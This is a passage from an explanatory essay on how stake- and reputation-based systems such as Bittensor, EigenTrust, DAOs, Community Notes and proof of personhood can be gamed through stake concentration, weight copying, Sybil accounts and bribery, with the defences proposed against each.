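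Clipping therefore stops a small validator from inflating a friend's score, but it doesn't restrain anyone with half the stake. Lui and Sun examined all 64 subnets that existed by February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half the subnets, less than 1% of wallets held a majority. These figures include wallets from nearly two years, many of which may have left. But in single-day snapshots, 1% to 2% of wallets still typically held a majority, which means three to five wallets in a full subnet. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets.

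Validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus, which made copying profitable. A validator could wait for the others' scores to appear, calculate the stake-weighted median and submit that. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that this paid better than honest work, since an honest validator sometimes disagrees with the rest. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) reports that some validators copied, and proves under simplified conditions that matching the consensus gives the highest reward in a single round.

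Bittensor now lets subnet owners hide scores for a set period, so that anyone copying them can see only old ones. This works when miners' performance changes quickly. If the rankings hardly change, the old scores are still accurate and copying them is still profitable.

Bittensor's measure of reliability is misleading when validators copy each other's scores. Ten validators may appear to agree on a miner when only one has tested it, and the nine that copied may have better records than the one that did the test. An attacker who corrupts that one validator then influences all ten scores.

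Stake is also a poor substitute for reputation because anyone with enough money can buy it immediately, without a record of good work, and then earn rewards that can buy more. Multiplying stake by a separate reputation score helps only a little. If a large token holder has a reputation of 0.5 and everyone else has 0.9, the large holder needs about 64% of the tokens for a majority instead of just over 50%. It could remove that disadvantage by voting sensibly on routine matters until its own score reached 0.9.

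### Concentration under stake and under scores

Bittensor's records allow a rough comparison between rewarding stake and rewarding reputation. A validator's pay depends heavily on stake, while a miner's depends on the scores validators give it and not on its own stake. The table uses Lui and Sun's averages across subnets. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one participant has nearly everything.

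| | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of stake | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gini coefficient of rewards | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between stake and rewards | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Correlation between performance and rewards | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Miners' rewards were much more evenly spread, which suggests that paying for scores concentrates power less than paying for stake. But this compares earnings rather than votes, and large token holders still determine the scores. One person may also run many miners, so rewards could be more concentrated than they appear. Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives miners' rewards, but rewards could also drive stake, because miners who earn more have more to stake.

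Lui and Sun also tested a cap on the stake that counts for each wallet. Setting it at the 88th percentile (the level that 88% of wallets fall below) raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (2023) found influence concentrated among a few validators on ten blockchains and proposed counting the square root of each validator's stake instead. Both methods reward a whale for splitting its stake between wallets, as quadratic voting does. Bittensor's limit of 256 places makes splitting harder, but a whale that fills many of those places also keeps other people out. The tests applied the methods to past data, so they couldn't show how whales would respond.

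### Attacks on a good name

A participant can behave well until a dishonest act is worth more than their reputation. Someone who approves 99 sound payments of $1,000 and then one fraudulent payment of $1 million still has a 99% record if every decision counts equally. Weighting decisions by value would cut that record to 9%, but only after the fraudulent payment had been approved. A DAO could instead limit people's influence over large payments until they have a record of sound decisions on similar sums.

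Some defences check for sudden changes in behaviour. Shome and Eiers mention FLDetector, which flags contributors to shared training whose updates no longer fit their past updates. An honest contributor whose data changes could also be flagged. Opentensor suggests mixing in tasks with known answers. If 1% of tasks are tests, the penalty for failing one has to be about 100 times the gain from cheating on a task to deter it, and someone with little stake or reputation may not have that much to lose.

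A participant with a bad record can return under a new name. This is worthwhile whenever newcomers have more influence than people with bad records. EigenTrust removes the incentive by not giving either group any influence, but this means it treats every honest newcomer like a known cheat.

People can also sell accounts. A DAO can make reputation points non-transferable, but its software can't stop a member from handing over a private key. Members who plan to leave have the most reason to sell because they no longer need their reputation. The same problem affects AI agents. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard with registries for agents' identities and reputations. An owner could build up an agent's reputation with one model and then replace it with another, so users would also need proof of which model is running.

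Finally, attackers can vouch for each other. Suppose Cara opens a second account, Dan, and the two give all their trust to each other. Their combined EigenTrust score is 32.8%, compared with 8.6% for Cara alone. Opening more accounts wouldn't raise it, because the group's total depends only on how much trust comes in from outside. Raising a to 0.5 cuts the group's share to 12.5%, but mainly by giving 62.5% of the power to Ana, whom the system's designers chose.

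### Newcomers and honest minorities

Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that miners on some Bittensor subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. Without miners' responses, a new validator can't produce good scores, and without good scores it can't persuade others to delegate stake to it. It can avoid this problem by copying other validators' scores, so the system pushes newcomers towards the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

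A DAO could reserve a fixed share of influence for newcomers. If that share were 10%, 1,000 false accounts could never control more than 10% of the total. But ten honest newcomers who joined at the same time would share the 10% with the false accounts, and would together have about 0.1% of the total influence.

A system that measures reputation by agreement penalises honest minorities. If BonkDAO had raised members' reputations for voting with the winning side, the few who opposed the theft would have lost influence and the attacker would have gained it. Delaying reputation updates helps if the DAO then judges each vote by its consequences instead of its popularity, but many decisions never produce a clear result.

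Community Notes avoids part of this problem because a minority's support can make a note more likely to appear. But it measures viewpoints on a single scale, which usually reflects political orientation. A linguistic or religious minority may disagree with both ends of that scale, and the algorithm cannot represent its view separately. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm failed to display roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes even when the raters were honest and unpolarised.

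### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood checks that each account belongs to a different person. World does this by scanning people's irises, and other projects rely on vouching or on meetings that everyone must attend at the same time. A zero-knowledge proof can then keep each person's identity private.

This is a useful base for reputation because it stops one person from posing as hundreds of contributors. If the system also gives each person a single lasting pseudonym, a cheat can't escape a bad record by opening a new account. But somebody who loses their reputation through a mistake or a stolen key can't start again either.

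Proof of personhood doesn't stop an attacker from paying real people. Fewer than ten ratings could change the status of some Community Notes, and recruiting that many people is easy. When turnout is low, giving each person one vote can make bribery cheaper. BonkDAO had about 18,000 members. If each had one vote and the quorum had been 1% of members, 180 people would have met it. At $20 each, their votes would have cost $3,600, whereas the actual attacker needed about $4 million of tokens. A briber would also have had to outvote any opponents, and one of the 180 might have exposed the plan.

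Secret ballots make bribery riskier for the attacker, but they don't help if voters hand over their accounts and the attacker casts the votes. Letting people secretly cancel a vote or replace a key makes rented accounts less dependable, but only if the owner wants to break the deal.

Proof of personhood also can't show that a person made the decision. Thousands of real people could let the same AI delegate vote for them, and each would pass the check. Any mistake by that delegate would carry the combined weight of their good reputations.
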